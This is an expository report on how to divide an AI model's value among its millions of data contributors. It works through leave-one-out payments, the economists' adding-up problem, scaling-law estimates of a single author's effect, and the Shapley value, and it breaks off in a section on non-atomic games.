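# Dividing the value of an AI model among millions of data contributors

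## A valuable whole made of negligible parts

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta train AI models on text, images, code and recordings produced by millions of people. Those people, and the organisations that hold such material, are a model's data contributors. The company that trains and sells the model is its developer. Deciding how much of a model's value should go to the contributors, and how they should share it, is a problem of fair division. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something jointly can split the proceeds. Economists faced a closely related problem in the 1890s, when they tried to explain how the value of a product divides into wages, rent and interest.

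An AI model may be worth billions of dollars, yet it would be practically the same if the developer had left out any one person's data. *Mark Zuckerberg* (Robertson, 2024), an article for the technology site The Verge, reports an interview in which Meta's chief executive said that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content". Zuckerberg said Meta would pay for some especially important content. If other creators objected, Meta would leave their work out, and he did not expect that to change the outcome much.

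Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist who studies the bargaining power that data gives people, replied the same month in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value …?* (Vincent, 2024). Vincent accepted that removing the work of a typical individual or small organisation would probably have close to zero effect on the benchmarks Meta cares about, and that a payment based on that effect would be small. But the claim matters commercially only if creators never coordinate. Wages in many trades depend on access to collective bargaining as well as on individual merit, and Vincent expects the same of data. If everybody demanded a stop to training, the production of models would more or less cease. Vincent does not want that to happen and uses the case only to show how much leverage people have in principle. Vincent is hopeful that people could organise on something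 like that scale, but concedes that there are grounds for pessimism. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) later developed the reply into a proposal for organisations that would bargain with AI companies on behalf of large groups of producers.

Meta has since paid for content, but from publishers rather than individuals. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports seven multi-year agreements with publishers in December 2025, then one with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year, and now one with Condé Nast. These fees are poor evidence of what an article adds to a model in training, since part of what Meta buys is current reporting that its assistant can use to answer questions. They do fit a pattern described in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* by the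 legal scholars Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), who write that the marginal value of a single work in a huge training corpus is "often close to zero" and that the price is usually for the corpus, or for access to it.

### Players, coalitions and worth

A cooperative game consists of a list of players and a number for every group of them. Each group, from one player up to all of them, is called a coalition. Its number, or worth, is the money it could produce with only its own data and resources. In principle, one could find each coalition's worth by training a separate model on its data and measuring what the model earned. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat machine learning as such a game, but score each model by its performance on test data. Converting those scores into money is a further step that is not trivial.

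Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each own a collection of translated sentences. Ana's and Ben's collections cover the same pair of languages and overlap heavily. Carla's covers a different pair.

| Coalition | Worth of the model it could train |
|---|---|
| Ana | $60 |
| Ben | $60 |
| Carla | $30 |
| Ana and Ben | $70 |
| Ana and Carla | $90 |
| Ben and Carla | $90 |
| All three | $100 |

A player's marginal contribution is the change in worth when that player joins a given coalition, so it depends on who is there already. Ana adds $60 when she joins Carla but only $10 when she joins Ben. A player's marginal contribution to the coalition of everyone else is called the leave-one-out value. Ana's is $10, because the three make $100 together and Ben and Carla could make $90 without her. Ben's is also $10, and Carla's is $30.

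A division rule takes the table of worths and returns a payment for each player. An equal split is a crude division rule because it ignores everything in the table except the last line. The natural first attempt at a better rule is to pay each person what they add. This fits a common idea of what people deserve, and it is how a buyer would decide whether a particular contributor is worth keeping. It also takes only one comparison per person.

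Leave-one-out fails in this example. The three values add up to $50, but the model is worth $100. Carla receives three times as much as Ana, although a model trained on Ana's data alone would be worth twice as much as one trained on Carla's alone. This happens because Ana's and Ben's data are each nearly superfluous when the other's is present. Removing both would reduce the model's value by $70, but their payments total $20.

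Ghorbani and Zou write this rule as V(D) − V(D − {i}), where V is the performance score, D the full set of data and i the contributor in question. The rule meets all three conditions they list for an equitable valuation, although they reject it for failing them. Leave-one-out payments give nothing to someone whose data never helps, they are equal for interchangeable contributors, and payments for two separate uses of the data sum to the payment for both together. The rule violates a fourth condition, that the payments add up to exactly the worth of the whole group. This condition is usually called efficiency, though Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) call it group rationality in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*.

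### One hundred million contributors

With three players the gap might look like a quirk of two overlapping collections. It gets larger with numbers. Take a model worth $10 billion and 100 million contributors, all of whom supply the same amount of equally useful data. Suppose that a share t of the data yields a share F(t) of the model's value, where

F(t) = t^0.1

All of this is an illustration and not a measurement, and identical contributors in particular are a fiction. The exponent is the elasticity of value with respect to data: one per cent more data raises the model's value by about a tenth of one per cent. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens. Half of the data would yield 93 per cent of the value, and a tenth of it 79 per cent. (At the very bottom the formula is absurd. It implies that a single contributor's data would support a model worth $1.6 billion. The leave-one-out calculation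 uses only the other end of the curve, where almost everyone is present.)

An equal split gives each contributor $100. The leave-one-out value is

$10 billion × [1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^0.1] ≈ $10

If one of 100 million contributors leaves, a model worth $10 billion loses a billionth of its value, or $10. Paying every contributor $10 would distribute $1 billion and leave $9 billion unallocated.

These figures illustrate both Zuckerberg's observation and Vincent's. The loss is $10 if one contributor leaves and $10 billion, or $100 per contributor, if they all leave together, even though the quality of each person's data is the same in both cases.

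### The adding-up problem

Wage theorists call this gap the adding-up problem. *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, a survey on the History of Economic Thought website, traces it to the American economist John Bates Clark. He held that if every worker and every owner of land or capital received their marginal product, the payments would exactly use up the output. Clark also thought this was fair, since each person "gets what he creates". His proof was loose, and the English economist Philip Wicksteed supplied a proper one.

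Wicksteed (1894), in *An Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws of Distribution*, asked whether the shares that theory assigns to the inputs "cover the product and are covered by it". The owner of an input K can insist on a certain rate of pay per unit "by threat of withdrawal". That rate is dP/dK, the amount by which the product P would fall if a small unit of K were withdrawn, so the input's total share is K × dP/dK. Wicksteed showed that these shares sum to P assuming constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every input by some number multiplies the product by the same number.

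A reviewer, A. W. Flux, noticed that this was a case of a theorem of Euler's. If multiplying all inputs by m multiplies the product by m^r, the marginal payments sum to r times the product. The payments therefore equal the product under constant returns (r = 1), fall short of it under diminishing returns (r < 1), and exceed it under increasing returns (r > 1). In the data example, only data varies and r is the elasticity, 0.1, so the payments came to a tenth of $10 billion. If value had grown in proportion to data, F(t) = t, each leave-one-out value would have been $100, and the payments would have summed to exactly $10 billion. If value had grown with the square of data, each would have been about $200, and the payments would have summed to about $20 billion, twice the model's value.

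The survey's own example is a field on which one labourer produces 10 units, two produce 18 and three produce 24. The third adds 6. If all three receive 6, the wage bill is 18 and 6 units remain. One might object that the first labourer added 10 and deserves 10. But equally able labourers have no natural order, and whoever happens to arrive last adds 6. (Averaging what each adds over every possible order of arrival gives 8 apiece, which does sum to 24; this is the idea behind the Shapley value.)

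In wage theory, the landowner has an obvious claim to the leftover 6 units. Land is an input too, and Wicksteed proved that under constant returns to land and labour together, the remainder is exactly land's own marginal product. The same reasoning could apply to AI, where data is one input beside computing power and engineers' work. If all of these inputs together had constant returns, marginal payments would give data $1 billion and the other inputs the remaining $9 billion. An economist of Wicksteed's school would say that no money is missing, since the $9 billion lacks an owner only if we assume that the whole $10 billion belongs to the data contributors.

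Constant returns are a strong assumption, though. Vilfredo Pareto and Francis Edgeworth objected that monopolies and indivisible equipment make it false in much of the economy, and Wicksteed gave up the claim that it holds universally. Léon Walras and Knut Wicksell then tried to derive the result from competition. In Wicksell's version, when returns diminish, everybody would rather own the business and keep the remainder than work for someone else, so would-be owners bid against each other for labour and capital until the remainder is gone. This seems unlikely to happen with data, because few contributors could found a rival developer. And, as Vincent and colleagues stress, information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition among its sellers pushes the price towards zero.

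Another objection concerned the size of the units. Friedrich von Wieser imagined three units of an input that produce 10 together and would produce 3 each in other employment. If one is removed, the other two are used elsewhere and produce 6. Each unit therefore seems responsible for 4, which adds up to 12 for the three. Alfred Marshall, Edgeworth and Clark answered that such units are too large, because marginal products concern very small changes. That answer does not explain the missing $9 billion. One contributor in 100 million is about as small as a unit can be, and the gap remains because it comes from the flattening of the curve. Large units do matter once the calculation includes the developer.

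### The pool game and the developer game

Jia and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed sum that a buyer will pay to train a model on many people's data. Their motivating case is a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer trains a model on a selection of them, and the payment goes to the patients. Jia and colleagues call this the data-only game, in which only the sellers of data are players. This report calls it the pool game, because the contributors divide a pool of money already set aside for data.

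The $100 and $10 payments above generously assume that the pool to be divided is the model's entire value. A smaller pool would reduce every payment by the same proportion. If the developer set aside $2 billion instead, an equal split would give each contributor $20, while leave-one-out payments would be $2 each and would still leave nine-tenths of the pool unassigned.

The paper's second game, which Jia and colleagues call the composite game, adds an analyst as a player who supplies the computation. A coalition without the analyst is worth nothing, and so is the analyst alone. A coalition of the analyst and some sellers is worth what those sellers' data would be worth in the first game. The developer game is the same game with the developer in place of the analyst.

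Paying everyone what they add fails here in the opposite direction, because the payments exceed the model's value. There is no model without the developer, so the developer's leave-one-out value is the full $10 billion. The contributors' values are still $10 each, or $1 billion in all, which brings the total to $11 billion. Treating the contributors as one bloc does not help, because there is no model without data either, so the bloc also adds $10 billion. Since both sides are indispensable, marginal contributions alone cannot determine how much of the value each should receive.

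How much should be paid for the data as a whole is therefore a separate question from how contributors should split the money, and evidence on one may not help answer the other. Knowing that removing one person's data lowers the model's value by $10 does not settle whether the pool should be $1 billion or $5 billion. Someone can also believe that identical contributors deserve identical payments whatever the size of the pool. Licensing deals already separate the two questions. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) examines 24 major data deals and finds that only 7 pay the people who created the data. In the other 17, the developer and an intermediary agreed on a total price, and the creators, including News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users, got no share.

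## How little one contribution changes a model

The $10 leave-one-out value came from an invented curve. Developers also have measured curves, called scaling laws, that relate the amount of training data to the quality of the model, measured by its loss. Lower loss means better prediction. Researchers compute loss by running the model on text it has not seen, taking the probability it gave to each actual next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and averaging the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

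### One author among ten trillion tokens

For a model of fixed size, a common form of the law is

loss = E + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. If a share s of the tokens disappears, D becomes D(1 − s) and the second term grows by a factor of (1 − s)^(−b). For small s this factor is very nearly 1 + bs, so the loss rises by about

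b × s × B/D^b

Take an author who wrote 100,000 of a model's 10 trillion tokens, about the length of a short novel. Here s is one in 100 million, the share that each contributor has in the running example. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens and obtained B = 528.7 and b = 0.2534. At 10 trillion tokens B/D^b is about 0.27, and removing the author raises the loss by

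0.2534 × 0.00000001 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0000000007

That is seven ten-billionths. On average, the model's probability for the correct next token would fall by less than a ten-millionth of one per cent.

This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because the standard error on B is larger than B itself and 10 trillion tokens is more than thirty times the largest quantity in the experiments. The constants of the older "Chinchilla" law, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces (B = 410.7, b = 0.28), give three ten-billionths. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula also errs by several per cent when a model is very large or very small for its data, because it assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. The paper proposes a version in which the two interact. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted that version too, and it predicted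 the results of their largest model better. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it implies about four ten-billionths. The three estimates of the author's effect are within a factor of three of one another, which is close enough for this purpose.

Nobody has observed an effect this small, and probably nobody will. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, because developers start each model from random numbers and shuffle the data. A number called the seed determines both the starting numbers and the order of the data. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with five different seeds. After they subtracted the error from testing on a limited sample of text, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.00267, about four million times the novel's effect. To detect that effect by comparing average losses, a developer would need more than 100 trillion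 training runs with the novel and as many without it.

Using the same seed for both runs does not seem to solve the problem. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model when both the starting numbers and the order of the data vary, and 0.0072 when only the order does. It also cites earlier findings that a very small disturbance is enough to cause most of this variation, and removing a novel is presumably such a disturbance.

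These figures come from small models because, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out, measuring seed noise on a large one costs too much. Even if the noise in a frontier model were a thousand times smaller, it would still be thousands of times larger than the author's effect. Benchmark scores are often a worse measure than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models whose accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when the order of the data stayed the same.

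### Measurements of individual influence

With small models and small datasets, researchers can afford to retrain thousands of times. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, took 1,000 film reviews and measured how much each one improved a simple classifier when they added it to random training sets of between 100 and 1,000 reviews. They averaged 1,000 trials for every review at every size. A review's average contribution fell in a regular way, approximately as

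c/k^α

where k is the size of the training set and c and α differ from one review to another. Across three datasets and three kinds of model, α was most often between 1 and 1.5. The scaling law for the whole dataset implies about the same thing: if loss falls as 1/D^b, the average contribution of one more token falls as 1/D^(1+b), which with Ajroldi's constant is an exponent of 1.25. (For simple classifiers there is also a theoretical ceiling. Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, show that one example added to m others can change the best achievable training error by at most 1/m.)

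Covert and colleagues then used several methods to pick 20 promising examples from a pool of 1,000. On a set of images, the best method raised accuracy by 3.28 percentage points when the training set held 100 images. When it held 1,000, a different method did best and raised accuracy by 0.18 points. The method that had done best at 100 images now added 0.05 points, about the same as picking at random, so the most useful examples depended on the size of the training set. Examples close to the border between two categories tended to keep their value longer, perhaps because a model trained on plenty of data has little left to learn from easy cases. These results are for small classifiers, and Covert and colleagues left large models to later work.

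An average can hide large differences between texts. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much one extra copy of a 512-token training passage would change the probability that a language model gives a particular answer. They approximated the effect mathematically, without retraining the model. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the question. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the extreme end of the distribution of influence followed a power law for most questions, so very influential passages are rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

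Even the most influential passages had little effect on their own. An influence of 1 would multiply an answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight questions that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, no passage had an influence above 1, and passages above 0.1, which raise the probability by about a tenth, were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. The concentration they found is also specific to each question. A passage that matters for an answer about inflation need not matter for one about computer code, so influence over everything the model does is probably spread more evenly than influence over a single answer.

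### Where one contribution is not small

The calculation for the novelist treats all tokens as interchangeable and measures their effect on broad, general text. A single contribution can matter much more when some tokens are more useful than others, or when the effect is measured on narrower text.

Suppose a developer can find only a billion tokens in some rare language. The same author now supplies one token in 10,000, and the formula gives a rise of 0.00007 in the loss on that language, roughly 100,000 times the earlier figure. The real effect is probably smaller, because the formula leaves out what the model carries over from other languages. It would still be well below seed noise, and its monetary value depends on how many paying customers use the language.

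Unique facts can have large effects on a narrow enough test. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of a set of mathematics problems to the web text they used to train small models. A single copy reduced the loss on those problems below the estimated minimum achievable with any amount of uncontaminated text. The problem set was a tiny part of the data, but nothing else in the data could have the same effect.

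Books give a less extreme example. Jia and Nagaraj (a different Jia from the one cited earlier) hid characters' names in passages from 12,916 books and asked models to fill them in. Some of the books were in Books3, a collection of pirated books. According to *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the study, Jia and Nagaraj estimated that inclusion in Books3 improved performance relative to the baseline by 21 to 23 per cent for GPT models and by 7 to 9 per cent for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model. A small Llama model showed no detectable effect. The gains were larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries elsewhere that could substitute for them. Recalling a book's own characters is about the most favourable test possible for that book, and a gain there need not make the model more useful for anything else.

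How much of a book a model can reproduce is a poor guide to what the developer's copy added. Understanding AI, in *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*, reports that the same model had memorised only 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. But people quote Harry Potter all over the web, so the model could presumably reproduce a good deal of it even if Meta had not trained on the book itself. *Sandman Slim* is less famous, so Meta's copy may account for most of the little that the model can reproduce. The difference in memorisation therefore doesn't show that J. K. Rowling's book was worth far more to Meta than Kadrey's.

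The amount AI developers pay for specialist data gives some indication of its value to them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* puts the annualised revenue of Mercor, which connects developers with experts who produce training material, at $450 million. Developers commission this material because they cannot find it on the web. The fees mostly reflect what experts charge for their time, so they are only a lower bound on what developers expect the data to be worth.

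Fresh news is irreplaceable for a short time. No older document describes a new election result, and the first outlet to report it may be the only source for an hour. Then other outlets repeat the facts, and the first report becomes one of hundreds.

A single document can matter much more when a model finds it by searching and reads it before replying. Its author then competes with those behind the handful of other pages the search returned, rather than with 100 million other authors, as in training. If only one page contains the answer, removing it ruins the reply. The developer can check this without retraining the model, by asking the question again without the page.

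### Why a group matters when its members do not

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a copyright case brought by authors, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California opened its order by observing that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of the data it is trained on. This can be true even if no single book has a detectable effect. The table applies Ajroldi's constants to groups of authors drawn at random from the 100 million who wrote the 10 trillion tokens, at 100,000 tokens each.

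| Authors who leave | Rise in loss | Sum of their individual effects | Rise as a multiple of seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000007 | 1/4,000,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.3 |
| 10 million | 0.007 | 0.007 | 3 |
| 50 million | 0.052 | 0.034 | 19 |
| 90 million | 0.21 | 0.06 | 80 |

Most of the effect is simple addition, since seven ten-billionths becomes noticeable when repeated ten million times. When a very large group is removed, the effect per author also grows, because each remaining author matters more in a smaller dataset. Once half of the authors have been removed, removing the next one raises the loss by 2.4 times as much as removing the first did, and once nine-tenths have been removed, by 18 times as much. Adding up leave-one-out values therefore understates what a large group contributes.

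These groups are random, so removing one removes a little of every kind of data. Removing a group that holds most of the text in one language, or most of the case notes on one disease, could reduce the model's performance in that area far more, even if the group had far fewer members. The scaling law cannot predict how much, because it has no term for what the tokens are about.

Experiments confirm that individual scores are unreliable for judging a group. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Coalson and colleagues, who scored training documents by how much each contributed to a small model's toxic language. Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing 50 per cent reduced it by a third, but raised the model's perplexity (another measure of prediction error) by 21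 per cent.

The documents may have been substitutes, so that the model could still learn from the remaining ones what it would have learned from those deleted. Matlin and colleagues instead stress that a whole document was the wrong unit. The scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and penalised about 2 per cent of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. So a small part of the data did have a large effect on this one behaviour, but it was scattered across many documents.

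### Small, undetectable or replaceable

Someone who calls one person's data nearly worthless could mean that it is worth very little money, that its effect on the model is too small to measure, or that other people's data would do just as well. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

In the running example, one contributor's departure costs the developer $10, and finding, checking and paying that person might cost more. *The Economics of AI Training Data* notes that deals with individual creators are smaller than the minimum AI companies will consider. HarperCollins, however, licensed books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. If every 100,000 tokens cost that much, a corpus of 10 trillion would cost $500 billion, so the average price of training data must be far lower. The $5,000 probably doesn't measure what one more book adds to a model either,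 because the buyer also gets clean text and legal permission.

An effect can be undetectable and still be worth a lot of money. About 3.8 million of the 100 million authors would have to leave before the loss rose by one standard deviation of seed noise. On the curve in the running example, losing that share of the data would cost the developer $39 million, though combining the two curves is imprecise because loss and revenue have no fixed exchange rate. The noise does prevent the developer from comparing individual authors by retraining. The developer can estimate from the slope of the curve that the average author adds $10, but retraining cannot show that one novelist added $15 and another $5.

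Replaceability depends on what other data the developer could get. All the calculations so far remove data without replacing it, but a developer who loses one novel can usually add another. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested replacement directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three separately sampled pools of a billion tokens. With the best settings, the losses were 2.9771, 2.9773 and 2.9759, so exchanging the entire training set for another of the same kind made almost no difference to the loss. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a model's training on three sets of data that had no text in common. The average scores over ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, although scores on one test of common sense varied by 1.7 points.

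Data can therefore be both valuable and replaceable. A random tenth of a web corpus is worth about $100 million on the running example's curve if the developer has to do without it, but almost nothing if another tenth is available. The only recordings of a dying language, by contrast, have no substitute but may never earn any money.

Both experiments needed a supply of similar text to draw the replacement from. A developer with such a supply can ignore any one contributor, but the supply may belong to other contributors who could also refuse, just as Ben could leave along with Ana.

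## The Shapley value and its drift towards equal shares

Ana's leave-one-out value is only $10 because Ben is still there when she leaves. If Ben had left first, her departure would have cost $60. In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that accounts for both cases. Under this rule, the players join one at a time, and each adds some value on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average of what that player adds across every possible joining order.

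### Every order of arrival

Three people can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | $60 | $10 | $30 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | $10 | $60 | $30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $35 | $35 | $30 |

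Each row adds up to $100, so the averages do too. Leave-one-out gave Carla three times as much as Ana, but the Shapley value gives Ana and Ben each slightly more than Carla, because each of them adds $60 in the half of the orders where the other has not yet arrived.

Listing the orders soon becomes hopeless (ten players have 3.6 million of them), but many orders are equivalent. What a player adds depends on who is already there, and not on the sequence in which those people came. The Shapley value of player i among N players is therefore

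φ(i) = (1/N) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / K(S)

Here v(S) is the worth of coalition S, and K(S) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S that the other players can form. The sum runs over every coalition without player i, including the empty one. The Shapley value is thus the player's average marginal contribution to coalitions of each size, averaged over the sizes. Ana adds $60 to the empty coalition, $35 on average to one other person, and $10 to both others, which again averages to $35.

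### Four axioms and one rule

Game theorists usually justify the rule by the same four conditions that leave-one-out had to meet. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists them as axioms: efficiency (payments add up to the whole), symmetry (equal pay for interchangeable players), the null player axiom (no pay for someone who never adds anything) and additivity (payments for separate uses sum). (Shapley himself needed only three axioms. His version of efficiency, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* reproduces, also covers null players.)

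Unlike leave-one-out, which fails efficiency, the Shapley value satisfies all four, and it is the only rule that does.

To see why, start with a simple game in which some group T produces $1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Everyone outside T is a null player and gets nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal payments, and efficiency makes those payments add up to $1. If T has four members, each must get 25 cents. Every other game is a sum of these simple games, each multiplied by a positive or negative amount, so additivity determines its payments too.

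The translators' game has four components. The first three are the $60 Ana brings, the $60 Ben brings and the $30 Carla brings. The fourth is a $50 loss that occurs only when Ana and Ben are both present, because together they are worth $70 rather than $120. They share that loss equally, so each ends up with $60 − $25 = $35. Carla overlaps with nobody and keeps her $30.

The conclusion is hard to avoid by rejecting additivity, the axiom least related to fairness, because the Shapley value can be derived without it. According to Hart, Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity and the null player axiom can both be replaced by the requirement that a player's payment depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Only the Shapley value meets this requirement together with efficiency and symmetry. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the four original axioms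 also don't need to hold for all games, only for those built from the game in question and the smaller games among its players.

Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell reached the same rule by correcting leave-one-out. They gave each coalition a second number, its potential, and paid each player the fall in potential when that player leaves. Only one set of potentials makes these payments add up to the coalition's worth for every coalition (apart from adding the same constant to all the potentials). In the example, the potential is 125 for all three people, 90 without Ana, 90 without Ben and 95 without Carla, so the payments are $35, $35 and $30.

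### From game theory to training data

Ghorbani and Zou introduced the rule to machine learning in 2019 as Data Shapley. They stated that any valuation satisfying the axioms other than efficiency must equal the Shapley formula up to an arbitrary constant. This cannot be quite right, because leave-one-out also satisfies those axioms and is not a multiple of the Shapley value. Adding efficiency excludes leave-one-out and fixes the constant. Omitting efficiency does little harm to the paper's experiments, which mostly rank data, but a payment scheme needs a fixed constant.

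Ghorbani and Zou trained models to predict breast cancer and skin cancer, using the records of 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Predictions got worse when they removed the patients with the highest values first, and better when they removed those with the lowest values first. Recruiting new patients who resembled the high-value ones improved the model faster than recruiting at random or by leave-one-out scores.

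In another test the players were 22 health centres rather than patients, and the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole but did not separate the sick from the healthy in Nottingham's records, and Ghorbani and Zou suspect this explains the negative value. If these values were payments, Nottingham would owe money to the other centres. A real scheme would probably pay Nottingham nothing, and would then have to reduce the other centres' payments to stay within the total.

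*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) estimated values for 1,000 images of handwritten digits and found that most were close to the average. The 367 images with the largest values accounted for about half of the total, compared with 500 if all the values had been equal.

### When no single example matters much

Jia and colleagues also proved that values must bunch together under certain conditions. Their main assumption is that the learning algorithm is uniformly stable: removing any one of k training examples changes the model's loss on any test example by at most C/k, where C is some constant. They also assume that losses have an upper limit and that a coalition's worth is this limit minus the average test loss. Then the Shapley values of any two of N contributors, with one example each, differ by at most

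2C × (1 + log(N − 1)) / (N − 1)

and this goes to zero as N grows.

The proof compares two contributors, Dan and Eve, who might join the same coalition of k others. Replacing Dan with Eve removes one example and adds another. Each step changes the coalition's worth by at most C/(k + 1), so the swap changes it by at most 2C/(k + 1). The difference between Dan's and Eve's Shapley values is the average effect of this swap over all coalition sizes from 0 to N − 2. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1) is at most 1 + log(N − 1), the difference is at most 2C(1 + log(N − 1))/(N − 1).

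Many simple algorithms are stable in this sense, including those that add a standard penalty for large parameters. Jia and colleagues warn that stability is difficult to prove for complex models such as deep neural networks, so the theorem gives no guarantee for large language models. In their test on a small linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes, a stronger penalty made the values more equal until the model no longer fitted the data well, after which the values spread out again.

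Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee nearly equal shares, because the bound shrinks like log N/N while an equal share of a fixed sum shrinks faster, like 1/N. The same argument works for money as for loss, so C can be set to $1 billion, which fits the running example's curve except at its very bottom. With 100 million contributors, the bound is $388 and an equal share is $100. The theorem is therefore compatible with one person earning nothing and another earning $388.

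Jia and colleagues say that giving each of N contributors 1/N of the total approximates the Shapley value when the bound is small enough. They measure the error as the square root of the sum of the squared individual errors. By that measure, paying nobody anything would also become an excellent approximation. If all true values are equal, the error from paying nothing is $10 billion divided by the square root of N, which goes to zero as N grows.

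Relative differences can in fact grow with numbers. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, kept one contributor fixed and added more and more others, drawn at random from the same population. In their model, a coalition's worth depends smoothly on its mix of data. A newcomer to a coalition of k people shifts the mix by roughly 1/k, and averaging 1/k over all coalition sizes gives about log N/N. The newcomer's Shapley value is then approximately

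(size of dataset / average size) × g × (log N) / N

where g is the rate at which worth rises as the mix moves towards that person's data. At 100 million contributors log N is about 18, so a person with a positive g can earn many times the equal share. Others have a negative g, because the mix cannot move towards everybody at once. The equal share is only the average of values that lie further and further apart relative to it, even though each of them goes to zero in dollars.

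In this model, two coalitions with the same mix have the same worth however much data each holds, which is the opposite extreme from a scaling law. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not cover worths produced by complex training procedures, and their experiment used synthetic data with at most 3,500 players. Both quantity and mix matter for a real model, so it is hard to say whether relative gaps would grow, but stability alone clearly does not remove them.

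### A continuum of players

In *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, Robert Aumann and Shapley (1968) went directly to the limit and studied games with infinitely many players, "in which no individual player has any special significance". Nobody can list the orders of arrival in such a game, so they needed another formula.

A good way to reach it is Guillermo Owen's version of the ordinary Shapley value, described in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022). Every other player is present with probability q, independently of the rest. Player i's value is the amount i adds on average, averaged again over all q from 0 to 1. Ana adds $10 if Ben is present and $60 if he is not, whether or not Carla is present, so she adds 60 − 50q dollars on average. Averaged over q, this is again $35.

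With three players, the coalition that results from q = 0.5 could be anything from nobody to everybody, but with 100 million it contains almost exactly half of the population and of every sizeable group within it. If a million contributors write in a rare language, about 500,000 of them will be in it, give or take 500. So with very many players, random coalitions are in effect small copies of the whole. *Values of games with infinitely many players* (Neyman, 2002) describes a player's value as the expected marginal contribution to "a perfect sample of size t", where t is equally likely to be any share from 0 to 1.

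In the pool game, a proportional sample of size t is worth $10 billion × F(t). One more contributor adds ($10 billion/N) × F′(t), where F′ is the slope of the curve, and the average of this over all t is

($10 billion / N) × [F(1) − F(0)] = $100

The answer depends only on the two ends of the curve, not on its slope, and F(1) − F(0) is 1 for any curve that starts at zero and ends at the full value. The curve in the running example, F(t) = t^0.1, still determines where the $100 comes from.

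| Share of the others already present | What one more contributor adds | Part of the $100 that comes from arriving by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5,012 | $50 |
| 1% | $631 | $63 |
| 10% | $79 | $79 |
| 50% | $19 | $93 |
| 100% | $10 | $100 |

Nearly two thirds of each payment reflects what the contributor would add to a model trained on less than a hundredth of the data. No developer wants a model trained on so little data, and the formula is least believable at that scale. This doesn't matter if all contributors are identical, but if they differ and their data interact, their payments can depend heavily on guesses about very small models.

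### Two types of contributor

Suppose that 1 per cent of the contributors, a million people, supply all the text in a rare language. Customers who use that language bring in $1 billion of the $10 billion the model earns, and text in the rare language doesn't help the model with other languages, or vice versa.

The continuum formula extends to this case. Let f(x, y) be the worth of a coalition that contains a share x of the rare-language contributors and a share y of everyone else. In the version that Mertens gives in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, the rare-language group receives in total

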